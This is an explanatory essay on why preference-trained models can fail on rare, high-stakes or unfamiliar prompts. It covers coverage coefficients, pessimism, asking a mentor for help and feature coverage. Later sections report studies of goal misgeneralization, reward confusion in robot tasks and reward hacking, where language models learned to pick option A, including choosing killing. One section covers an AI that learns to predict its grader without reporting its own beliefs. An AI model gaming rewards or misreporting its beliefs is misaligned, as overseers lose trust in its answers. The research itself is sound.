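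Methods that subtract a penalty for uncertainty need an estimate of how uncertain the reward model's score is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that standard reward models give a single score with no principled measure of uncertainty. They propose predicting a distribution of rewards and using −β log E[exp(−r/β)] as the pessimistic score. If the predicted distribution gives rewards of 0 and 2 equal probability for the emoji answer and β = 0.05, this score is about 0.03. If the distribution wrongly puts all its probability on 2, the score stays at 2.

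Pessimism still cannot make the trained policy give a safe answer that the reference policy almost never gives. If the reference policy refused the bomb request once in a million tries, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.05 would keep the trained policy's refusals rare, even with a perfectly accurate reward model. A KL penalty of the same strength would let it refuse almost every time.

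## A rare prompt with high stakes

The emoji answer to the bomb request was a rare response to a familiar prompt, but the prompt itself can also be rare. Suppose one in a million prompts sent to a medical chatbot is about a certain poisoning. Two first-aid instructions, A and B, are plausible, but one saves the patient and the other kills. The reference policy gives each half the time, so the coverage coefficient at this prompt is at most 2. Yet the prompt may never have come up while developers were collecting data, so annotators may never have compared A with B.

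### Guarantees that average over prompts

Zhu and colleagues define regret as an average over prompts from a fixed distribution, and Zhan and colleagues average over starting states in the same way. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) also fixes one prompt distribution, and it adds a coverage assumption for responses only, because the recorded responses come from a different policy than the one being learned. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) includes a separate error term for sampling prompts, but this term only limits the gap between the average over sampled prompts and the average over all prompts.

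These theorems assume coverage of prompts and measure only coverage of responses. One can measure prompt coverage in the same way as response coverage. If ρ(x) is the probability of a prompt in training and q(x) is its probability in use, the prompt coverage coefficient is

C_prompt = max q(x)/ρ(x)

When annotators compare single actions, Zhan and colleagues include a ratio of this kind for states. They point out that the learner can choose which actions to show annotators but cannot control which states come up.

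If training and use have the same prompt distribution, C_prompt is 1, but average performance over all prompts doesn't matter to the poisoning patient. To measure how the chatbot performs on poisonings, we take q to be the training distribution restricted to poisoning prompts, which have probability p. C_prompt is then 1/p, or one million.

### From average regret to regret in the event

Write R_in for the average regret on prompts in the event and R_out for the average regret on all others. The overall average regret e satisfies

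e = p · R_in + (1 − p) · R_out

If regret is never negative at any prompt, the second term is at least zero, and therefore

R_in ≤ e/p

An average regret of 0.01 is low on a scale from 0 to 1, but if p is one in a million, it only implies R_in ≤ 10,000. This is no restriction, since regret cannot exceed 1. The chatbot could give the fatal instruction every time it received this prompt and add only 0.000001 to its average regret.

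The step from e to e/p requires a comparator that gives the best available response at every prompt. Against any other comparator, regret can be negative at some prompts, and gains at those prompts can offset a loss on the rare ones. Suppose the learned policy earns 0.01 more than the comparator on ordinary prompts and 1 less on poisonings. Its average regret is about −0.01, so it looks like an improvement. Even a gain of one millionth on ordinary prompts would offset the total failure on poisonings. A policy guaranteed to do at least as well as the reference policy on average can therefore still do much worse in a rare emergency.

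A guarantee that holds for every comparator at once can repair this step. The analyst chooses a comparator that copies the learned policy outside the event and gives the best response inside it. All the regret against this comparator comes from the event, so it equals p · R_in, and dividing the bound by p gives a valid bound on R_in. The data must then cover the learned policy's responses to ordinary prompts, and dividing by p still loosens the bound.

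An average coverage coefficient can also be low even when a rare prompt is poorly covered. If the reference policy gives the right instruction only once in 10,000 tries, the coefficient at that prompt is 10,000, but that adds only 0.01 to the average over all prompts.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove single-prompt bounds for best-of-N sampling, which avoid this averaging. But to apply them to the poisoning, a developer needs to know the reward model's error there. An overall mean squared error of 0.0001 doesn't usefully limit that error, because it allows a mean squared error of up to 0.0001/p = 100 in the event, and the largest possible value is 1.

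### How many labels the event needs

If annotators label 100,000 prompts drawn at random, the chance that none of them falls in the event is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 90%

A held-out test of the same size has the same 90% chance of missing it. A chatbot that receives 10 million prompts a day would encounter the event about ten times daily.

There may also be many such emergencies. If there were 1,000 different ones, each with a probability of one in a million, about 905 would not appear in the 100,000 labels. Together, all 1,000 would make up one prompt in 1,000, so emergencies as a group would not be very rare.

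To estimate how many labels would be enough, we assume that all constants are 1 and that regret falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. The target is a regret of at most 0.1 when the event occurs.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Limit average regret, then divide by p | 100 trillion |
| Label random prompts, but analyse those in the event separately | 100 million |
| Label only prompts in the event | 100 |

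The first method needs an average regret of 0.0000001, which takes 10¹⁴ labels if regret falls as 1/√n. That is far more than learning requires, because 10¹⁴ random labels would include about 100 million from the event. Most of these labels are needed because the method uses an average to draw a conclusion about a small part of the distribution. If regret fell as 1/n, as it does in some results for objectives with a KL penalty, the first method would need only 10 million labels.

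The figure of 100 labels assumes that the event involves a single question with one right answer. If it contains many unrelated questions, each would need about 100 labels. Developers must also be able to recognize or write prompts in the event, which is difficult if nobody has thought of the emergency.

Another kind of analysis leads to a similar number. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* proves that training only on sampled prompts recovers a linear reward function exactly if there are enough of them. The theorem assumes that responses vary by at least σ, on average over prompts, in every feature direction. If feature vectors have length at most 1, it also requires more than 128/σ² prompts, multiplied by further factors. If some feature varies only between responses to the poisoning prompt, σ is at most one millionth, so the theorem requires more than 10¹⁴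 prompts. Noisy labels are not the reason for this large number, because the analysis assumes that the learner is given the true reward of each response.

### Two worlds with the same data

No better algorithm or proof can remove the problem without further information. The e/p bound is only an upper limit, so it does not establish this, but a simple argument does.

Suppose two worlds have the same prompts and reference policy, and their rewards differ only on poisonings. On those prompts, A has a reward of 1 and B has 0 in the first world, and the rewards are swapped in the second. If no labelled prompt is about a poisoning, annotators produce the same data in both worlds, so any algorithm chooses A on poisonings with the same probability a. Its regret on these prompts is 1 − a in the first world and a in the second. These add up to 1, so regret is at least ½ in at least one of the worlds.

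Random sampling misses the event with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For any algorithm, the expected regret in the event is therefore at least

½ · (1 − p)ⁿ

in at least one of the two worlds. With 100,000 labels, this is about 0.45. The argument applies equally to greedy learning, DPO and pessimism, and a larger network does not help. The class of reward functions can contain both candidates, so realizability holds, and the reference policy covers both responses.

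The argument assumes that the two worlds are equally plausible before anyone looks at the labels. A language model's pretraining data may include medical textbooks that describe the poisoning, in which case its reference policy would probably favour the right instruction. Preference data about other prompts can also help if the reward depends on features they share with the poisoning prompt. The first advantage comes from pretraining and the second from an assumption about how rewards generalize, and a coverage coefficient for responses doesn't measure either.

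### When labels in the event are noisy or misleading

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, gives a version of the two-world argument in which some labels do come from the event. The event has probability α, and ε measures how far the labels in it depart from an even split. Labels on other prompts carry no information about which world is real. Let γ be the average reward lost by taking the wrong action throughout the event. For the poisoning, this is α times the difference in reward between A and B. The paper's lower bound on worst-case regret after n queries is

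(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε)

The paper also states an upper bound that is meant to match. If an oracle identifies prompts in the event, a majority vote over their labels reduces the regret to η after at most

(1/(2αε²)) · log(γ/η)

queries.

The paper's definitions do not support this upper bound. Under them, labels favour the truly better action with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. The better action also differs between the worlds, so the two changes cancel. With ε = 0.1, labels favour the same action with probability 0.6 in both worlds.

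| | World + | World − |
|---|---|---|
| Better action | A | B |
| Labels that favour the better action | 60% | 40% |
| Labels that favour A | 60% | 60% |

Annotators produce identical labels in the two worlds, and the majority vote eventually picks A in both, so it is wrong in one of them however many labels it uses. The lower bound remains true but is far too weak, because the worst-case regret is at least γ/2 at every n. Gaikwad's proofs instead compare labels that favour A with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. The definitions would fit the proofs if labels favoured the better action 60% of the time in both worlds, but the labels would then be merely noisy, and the paper describes them as systematically biased.

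With that correction, the two bounds are reasonably close. For α of one in a million and ε = 0.1, reducing regret in the event to 10% of its maximum takes at least 11 million random prompts by the lower bound and at most 115 million by the upper bound. These figures count the prompts the learner inspects. Of the 115 million, only about 115 need labels, because the oracle discards the rest.

A real detector would also raise false alarms. Suppose it finds 90% of prompts in the event and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Finding 115 true cases would then require checking about 128,000 flagged prompts. The paper's formula for an imperfect detector includes the share of true cases the detector finds but not its false-alarm rate.

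Annotators without medical training may consistently prefer the more reassuring instruction, whether or not it is right. If the learner has no information about whether annotators are reliable on poisonings, the same labels are consistent with the reassuring instruction being right or wrong, and collecting more of them does not help. Collecting labels specifically on poisoning prompts is useful only if the annotators can recognize the better response.

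### Pessimism needs a safe default

Pessimism doesn't help a learner choose between the two instructions in an unlabelled emergency. It penalises responses whose rewards are uncertain, and the learner knows equally little about both. The worst plausible reward is 0 for both A and B, so they remain tied after the penalty.

A learner that evaluates whole policies does slightly better. If a policy gives A with probability a, its worst-case reward in the event is the smaller of a and 1 − a. This is highest at a = ½, so the pessimistic policy gives A half the time.

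The result changes again if the learner measures reward relative to the reference policy, as Zhan and colleagues recommend for comparisons. Let a₀ be the probability that the reference policy gives A. The learned policy's advantage is a − a₀ in one world and a₀ − a in the other, so its worst case is −|a − a₀|. The best choice is a = a₀, which copies the reference policy. Copying prevents training from making the chatbot worse in the emergency, but if the reference policy usually gives the fatal instruction, the learned policy will too.

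Pessimism can prevent a disaster if a third response has a known value. Suppose the right instruction has a reward of 0, the wrong one has −1,000, and referring the patient to a poison centre has −1 because of the delay. Choosing between the two instructions by coin toss has an expected reward of −500, so a pessimistic learner refers the patient without needing to know which instruction is right.

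The learner still needs a source for the value of −1. Comparisons on ordinary prompts do not provide it, because they measure only differences between responses to the same prompt. They may also mislead the learner, since annotators usually prefer a helpful answer to a referral. Referral is also safe only if someone competent is available in time. For example, it is not safe for a car to hand control to its driver one second before a collision.

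Gaikwad briefly describes a similar option, in which the learner refers a prompt to a human, for a fixed penalty, whenever it is unsure which world is real. With no labels from the event, it keeps assigning each world a probability of one half, so it refers every prompt about a poisoning.

### Asking for help when mistakes are irreversible

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when an agent can learn to ask for help at the right moments. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff for a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The agent never observes these payoffs. Their product is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether, and regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

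The first result is that if the agent asks the mentor on a vanishing fraction of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as T grows, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections and chooses the right action in each independently, so advice about one section does not help in another.

For example, suppose an agent takes a million steps across 10,000 equally likely sections and asks for help 1,000 times. At least 90% of the sections never receive any advice, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of these. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

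Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result under two assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy comes from a class that a learner could master if mistakes were harmless, with some additional conditions on the inputs for certain classes. The second, called local generalization, is that the agent can transfer advice between similar inputs. Formally, using the mentor's action for input x′ at input x reduces the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′.

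Their algorithm maintains a weighted set of candidate policies and sometimes asks the mentor at random to learn which ones are accurate. At other steps, it picks a candidate policy and checks the action it proposes. If the mentor has not shown that action on a sufficiently similar input, the agent asks for help. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits how harmful each one can be.

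With two possible actions and inputs described by m numbers, regret over T steps is of order T^(−1/(2m+1)) and the number of questions is of order T^((4m+1)/(4m+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. Both regret and the share of steps that involve a question approach zero as T grows. For a million steps, the formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions when m = 1, and a regret of about 0.52 and 720,000 questions when m = 10. A language model represents its inputs with thousands of numbers, so the guarantee would be useful only if a much smaller description were enough to identify similar situations.

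A safe mentor provides the default that pessimism lacks, because an agent that asks for help receives the mentor's payoff. The theorems also allow an unsafe mentor, but they guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as that mentor. Plaut and colleagues therefore recommend a mentor who is almost always safe for high-stakes applications, and suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to tasks where actions permanently change the environment. The agent's total regret and number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Both papers allow the agent to ask for help during use, which a model trained once on fixed comparisons can do only if its developers build in a way to refer cases to people.

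### High stakes and the range of rewards

One objection is that average regret already accounts for stakes. If a clumsy sentence lowers the reward by one unit, a fatal instruction that is a million times as harmful should lower it by a million. An event with a probability of one in a million can then add as much as 1 to average regret, so an average regret of 0.01 would limit the loss in that event to 10,000 units, or 1% of the maximum.

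This is correct, but it makes the average much harder to estimate. Even if annotators gave numerical scores, a typical regret bound would grow in proportion to the reward range. With a bound of 1,000,000/√n, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 0.01 would take 10¹⁶ labels.

Comparisons make the problem worse because the Bradley-Terry curve is flat at its ends. If the largest reward gap is R, the curve's smallest slope is 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), and the regret bounds of Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues contain the inverse of this slope. The required number of labels grows with the square of that inverse.

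| Largest reward gap | Chance that an annotator picks the worse response | Inverse slope | Labels needed, relative to a very small gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5.1 | 1.6 times |
| 5 | 0.7% | 150 | 1,400 times |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 22,000 | 30 million times |
| 20 | 0.0000002% | 490 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ times |

When the gap between two responses is large, a single comparison will almost certainly show which is better, if the data contains one. The size of the gap is harder to measure. In 10,000 comparisons, annotators would probably prefer the good response every time, whether the bad one was 10 units worse or 20. The size matters when a learner has to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely benefit, or when its reward model cannot fit every prompt, so fitting some better means fitting others worse.

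Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that this exponential factor reflects a real weakness of existing algorithms, not just loose proofs. Dividing the error in a predicted preference probability by the slope of the curve gives the error in reward. If annotators compare each new response with a much worse one, the new response nearly always wins, and the result provides little information about how to improve it.

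The method compares new responses with increasingly good opponents. If a response is at most 1 unit better than its opponent, its reward shortfall from the best response is at most 20R times the difference between the two responses' chances of beating that opponent. For R = 10 the multiplier is 200, compared with an inverse slope of about 22,000. The number of labels then grows polynomially with the reward range instead of exponentially. But the method needs new comparisons throughout training, and its regret is still an average over prompts.

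High stakes do not always produce a large Bradley-Terry gap, because the model infers rewards from how consistently annotators agree. If annotators can identify the right first-aid instruction only 60% of the time, the estimated gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If they prefer a polite answer to a rude one 95% of the time, the gap is about 2.9. A reward model trained on these choices would give politeness a gap about seven times as large as the one for correct first aid, even though the patient's life depends on the first aid. Better coverage of the poisoning prompt would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this mismatch.

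### When an average is good enough

All this matters much less if no single mistake is serious. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

A chatbot that answers 10 million prompts a day gets a one-in-a-million prompt about ten times a day. If it answers half of these wrongly, it makes five mistakes a day. This hardly matters if the prompts ask for an obscure recipe, but if they are about poisonings, five people a day could die.

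Christiano's formal goal limits the total loss over T decisions, relative to a system that does what people want, to the order of

D · k · √T

Here D is the largest loss that one decision can cause, and k is the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from its mistakes. Ignoring constants, with D = 1 and k = 100, the loss is about 0.1 per decision after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million. With D = 1,000,000 and the same k, the loss is still 10,000 per decision after 100 million.

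In a low-stakes setting, changes in the prompt distribution are not a serious problem. When unfamiliar prompts arrive, the system may do badly for a while, but developers label the new prompts and retrain it before the mistakes do much damage. Christiano acknowledges that the supporting theorem requires a convex loss function, which neural networks don't have, and gives informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them.

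A model trained once on fixed data never learns from its later mistakes, so k is at least as large as T. The limit then exceeds D · T, the loss if every decision were as bad as possible. For such a model, relying on averages is justified only if individual losses are small and the prompt distribution stays the same.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its decisions has low stakes. Christiano points out that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. The definition of low stakes also requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or take resources from people, which is a strong condition for a capable agent.

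Christiano divides the full problem into low stakes and handling catastrophes, and says the second part is harder to formulate. One possible formulation is the product of payoffs, which Plaut and colleagues use. In the standard theory of online learning, an average regret of 0.001 per step is a good result. But if each step instead carries a 0.001 chance of irreversible disaster, the probability of getting through 10,000 steps safely is about 1 in 22,000.

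## A new situation made of familiar features

A learner can handle the unlabelled poisoning prompt only if something constrains the rewards there. New prompts usually share features with old ones, which can provide that constraint. Suppose the reward for a medical answer depends only on its accuracy and clarity. Annotators' comparisons of answers about headaches and sprains then show how much they value accuracy relative to clarity. The same trade-off determines which first-aid instruction is better for poisoning, even though nobody labelled either one.

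This is the strongest formal argument for trusting a preference-trained model outside its training data. It holds only if the comparisons vary in the relevant features and the true reward depends on those features in the way the learner assumes.

### Covering directions instead of situations

Take again the linear reward θ·φ(x, y) of Zhu and colleagues and their matrix Σ, which records how much the features of compared responses differ in each direction. If the learner's weights are wrong by u, its mean squared error on the recorded reward gaps is uᵀΣu. For a new pair of responses whose features differ by v, the error in the predicted gap is u·v. If Σ is invertible, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

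(u·v)² ≤ (vᵀΣ⁻¹v) · (uᵀΣu)

The factor vᵀΣ⁻¹v is a feature coverage coefficient. It measures coverage of features, as the probability ratio measures coverage of responses. Its square root is the length of v in the inverse covariance norm, which gives more weight to directions in which the data vary less.

Suppose the two responses differ only in accuracy, by one unit, in half the recorded comparisons, and only in clarity, by one unit, in the other half. At the poisoning prompt, instruction A is one unit more accurate than B and one unit less clear, so v = (1, −1) and the feature coefficient is 2 + 2 = 4. The squared error in the predicted gap is therefore at most four times the mean squared error on the data. The prompt coverage coefficient is infinite, because no labelled prompt was about a poisoning. If the responses differed in accuracy in only 1% of the comparisons and in clarity in the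 rest, the feature coefficient would rise to about 101.

Several recent papers define coefficients of this kind for whole policies. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest C such that, in every direction, the features vary at most C times as much under the new policy as under the reference policy. This C never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be much smaller. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) proves a similar inequality and describes feature coverage as the tightest known notion of coverage for linear function classes.

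The improvement depends on responses sharing features. If every response has its own feature, comparisons among some responses provide no information about the others, and the coefficient can be as large as a probability ratio. Kim and colleagues use this case to derive a lower bound. With n fixed comparisons from the reference policy, any learner's worst-case expected KL divergence from the best policy is at least of order C/n or 1/d², whichever is smaller, where d is the number of features.

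Che notes that feature coverage and realizability together are enough for supervised learning, but Wang, Foster and Kakade proved that they are not enough for multi-step tasks. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proposes a coefficient called feature-dynamics coverage for evaluating a policy in such tasks. Under Bellman completeness, this coefficient reduces to the usual linear coverage coefficient.

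### A response that nobody labelled

Song and colleagues give a small example in which the learner finds the best response even though it is missing from the data. For a single prompt, the reference policy gives each of three responses a third of the time. Annotators compare only the first two. The last column shows the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1.

| Response | Features | True reward | In the comparisons | Probability after training |
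|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | Yes | 0.01% |
| 2 | (½, ½) | 5.5 | Yes | 1.1% |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 10 | No | 98.9% |

These rewards use the weights (1, 10). The paper prints them as (10, 1), which would make the third response the worst, but its conclusion that training promotes this response requires (1, 10).

The features change by (−½, ½) from response 1 to response 2 and by the same amount from response 2 to response 3, so a linear model must give both changes the same value. Once the comparisons show that response 2 is 4.5 points better than response 1, response 3 must be 4.5 points better than response 2. DPO gives the same result if the policy is also linear in the features, because training then cannot change the probability of response 3 independently of the other two. With the printed weights, the learner would correctly learn to avoid response 3.

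Extrapolation also magnifies errors. Response 3 is twice as far from response 1 as response 2 is, so if the learner estimates the gap between responses 1 and 2 as 4 instead of 4.5, it will put response 3 ahead of response 1 by 8 instead of 9.

The comparisons never measure the direction (1, 1), so Σ has no inverse here. This isn't a problem, because a change in that direction would raise all three rewards equally. A pseudo-inverse ignores unmeasured directions and gives the right coefficient as long as v has no component in them.

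Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them, whose features spanned all 16 directions, and left out the best response. Both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely. This result offers a benign explanation for practitioners' observation that DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response.

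### What a shift costs when the model is right

The same idea has a general form in statistics. Under covariate shift, the inputs change between training and use, but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A model is well-specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true relation. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that ordinary maximum likelihood, fitted to the training data without any correction, is then as good as any method up to a constant factor. Given enough data, its excess prediction loss on the new inputs is of order

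Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n

ignoring logarithms. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and new inputs, which measure how much the labels reveal about each combination of parameters. In linear regression, the trace is the average of the feature coverage coefficient over the new inputs.

The result requires no limit on probability ratios. Suppose the training inputs are ten independent standard normal variables, and their mean vector shifts by a distance of 10 when the learner is used. The trace rises from 10 to 110, so the learner needs about 11 times as much data for the same accuracy. The average probability ratio is e¹⁰⁰, a 44-digit number, so a bound based on that ratio would be useless.

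The Bradley-Terry model with linear rewards is a logistic regression on feature differences, and Ge and colleagues also analyse logistic regression. When inputs on a sphere shift by a distance r at right angles to the true weights, the loss is of order (d + r²)/n, where n is the sample size. But their proof needs n to be at least of order d⁴(1 + r⁶), which is about 10 billion for d = 10 and r = 10. They acknowledge that far fewer samples may be enough.

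If the model is wrong, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer even with unlimited data. For example, a line fitted to one part of a curve usually fits other parts poorly. The standard correction weights each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. Ge and colleagues' guarantee for this method assumes that ratio is bounded, so it requires density coverage, which isn't needed when the model is correct.

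They argue that the well-specified case, where some setting of the parameters is right, is increasingly relevant because modern models are so flexible. Flexibility does make this case more likely. However, their theorem also requires an invertible I_S, meaning that the training data must distinguish every combination of parameters, and a more flexible model has more combinations to distinguish.

### Features that never come apart

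Suppose the features of a response include whether it is good for the user and whether the rater approves of it, each scored 0 or 1. In the training data the two always coincide. Every informative comparison then has a feature difference of (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and Σ is proportional to

[ 1 1 ]
[ 1 1 ]

Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives zero, so the data do not vary in the direction that separates the two features. Any two pairs of weights with the same sum fit the comparisons equally well.

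| Weights on (good, approved) | Reward gap in training | Gap between a good, unapproved response and a bad, approved one |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The first and last rows imply opposite behaviour when the features no longer occur together. This is the two-world argument again, except that the prompts can be common and the labels plentiful. All three rows would still fit the data equally well after a million more comparisons of the same kind.

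Details unrelated to the labels can still determine which weights the learner ends up with. In this example, gradient descent starting from zero gives equal weights. If the network represents approval on a scale three times as large, the weights for a training gap of 1 become 0.1 and 0.3. The bad, approved response then scores higher by 0.8.

If a fraction s of the comparisons separates the features, the coefficient in that direction falls from infinity to 1/s. One comparison in 1,000 gives a coefficient of 1,000, which is poor coverage but far better than none. A developer who suspects the problem can therefore fix it for most coinciding features by collecting some examples where the features differ.

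Approval is a harder case because the rater also supplies the label. When a rater disapproves of a good response, the label counts against it. Adding comparisons that include such responses would make Σ invertible, and the learner would correctly infer that approval determines the labels. The "true reward" in all these theorems is whatever generates the annotators' choices, so better coverage of approval improves the estimate of approval.

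Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of this dilemma for systems that answer questions. In one of their examples, a human engineer grades an AI's judgements of whether code is correct. If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs optimally gives the answers the engineer would give. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training is what they call ambiguous between two goals, reporting the AI's real beliefs and predicting the engineer, because both lead to the same best policies in every training situation. The AI may then learn either goal.

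The second result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. With that assumption, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition of ambiguity. The theorem rules out certainty, but it does not show how often real training would produce the wrong system, and it does not rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

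Pessimism can help if the learner's list includes both features. Suppose the learner must choose among a good, unapproved response, a bad, approved one, and a compromise that scores ½ on both features. If the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, each of the first two could be worth as little as 0, but the compromise is always worth ½, so a pessimistic learner picks it.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

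The best-known demonstration of coinciding features comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards only collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on.

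An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava.

A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows that a training method can favour one feature even when the reward does not. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, so the reward was equally compatible with learning colour or shape. They then offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned colour rather than shape.

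A little variety in training can be enough to separate features that usually occur together. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze task with cheese placed near one corner, however, Langosco and colleagues had to make the placement region quite large before the agent stopped relying on location. All these fixes require someone to guess which features might stop occurring together.

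Good performance in familiar situations is no evidence that a repair has worked. In two of the environments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), every training method scored highly on levels where the intended goal and the proxy agreed, but their scores differed on levels where the goal and the proxy disagreed.

### Reward models that learned the wrong feature

The CoinRun agents received the correct reward throughout training, so the error arose in the policy. In preference learning, the reward model can make the same kind of mistake before the policy is trained on it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and treats it as a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on features that merely accompany the real cause.

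In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), Tien, He and colleagues ran experiments on three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they generated 52,326 comparisons from a known reward function, fitted a neural network to them and trained a robot on the learned reward. They trained another robot on the true reward as a baseline. The results are averages over three runs.

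| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In each task, the learned reward was higher for the failing robot than for the successful one, so the training algorithm was not at fault. In the reaching task, fast arm movements were slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained robot just spun its arm. Removing features that had no effect on the true reward greatly improved performance on this task.

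The feeding task failed for a different reason. The reward model used the right feature, the distance between spoon and mouth, but learned the wrong function of it. In most recorded attempts the spoon approached the patient's mouth from the front. The model learned to give higher reward to a smaller signed distance, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

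These robots had no penalty for leaving the data, so the results do not show how a well-designed pessimistic method would perform. Tien and colleagues also tried adding an estimated KL penalty, which made performance worse. They believe the robot exploited errors in the estimate.

### A shortcut in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models on 1,266 of them. In one version of the training data, the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

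The models were then tested on 135 new questions with the answers in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 26% and chose A 99% of the time. The same model trained with shuffled answers scored about 67%. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%. Larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems despite the same ambiguous reward, so an ambiguous reward does not always lead to the shortcut.

Some models could still solve the problems. On about 19% of test questions, Qwen2.5-3B worked out the correct number and then chose the wrong option, usually A. An AI judge that assessed the reasoning more loosely put the figure at 66%.

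The habit also spread to unrelated questions. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it by honest work. It chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. After 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A. This result comes from a single prompt and a small model trained with an answer key instead of human comparisons. But swapping the options does show that the model was choosing by position and had not learned to prefer the harmful option.

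### What the labels cannot check

A developer can compute vᵀΣ⁻¹v for a new prompt without labels, because it depends only on features. A large value is a warning that the comparisons provide little information about the choice, but a small value is reassuring only if the list of features is right.

Suppose the list contains approval but not whether a response is good for the user. Σ is then a single number with no missing direction, and the coefficient for choosing between an approved and an unapproved response is about 1. The learner confidently picks the approved response, and pessimism does not flag the choice as uncertain, because none of the plausible rewards depends on the missing feature. In one of Tien and colleagues' experiments on the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model lowered success from 97.3% to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled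 the food on the way. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the view contained enough information to do the task but not to learn what people wanted.

A longer list of features is more likely to include the right ones but is harder to cover. With 4,096 features, Σ can have an inverse only if the data contain at least 4,096 linearly independent feature differences. If two features always coincide in the data, Σ has no inverse however large the dataset is, because the data can't separate the two features' effects.

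The features must also keep their meaning in the new situation. Knowing how much people value accuracy is enough to choose a response in the poisoning case only if the model can identify which first-aid instruction is accurate. The linear theorems assume that it can, because they treat φ as known everywhere. Preference labels on headaches and sprains can't be used to check that assumption for poisoning.

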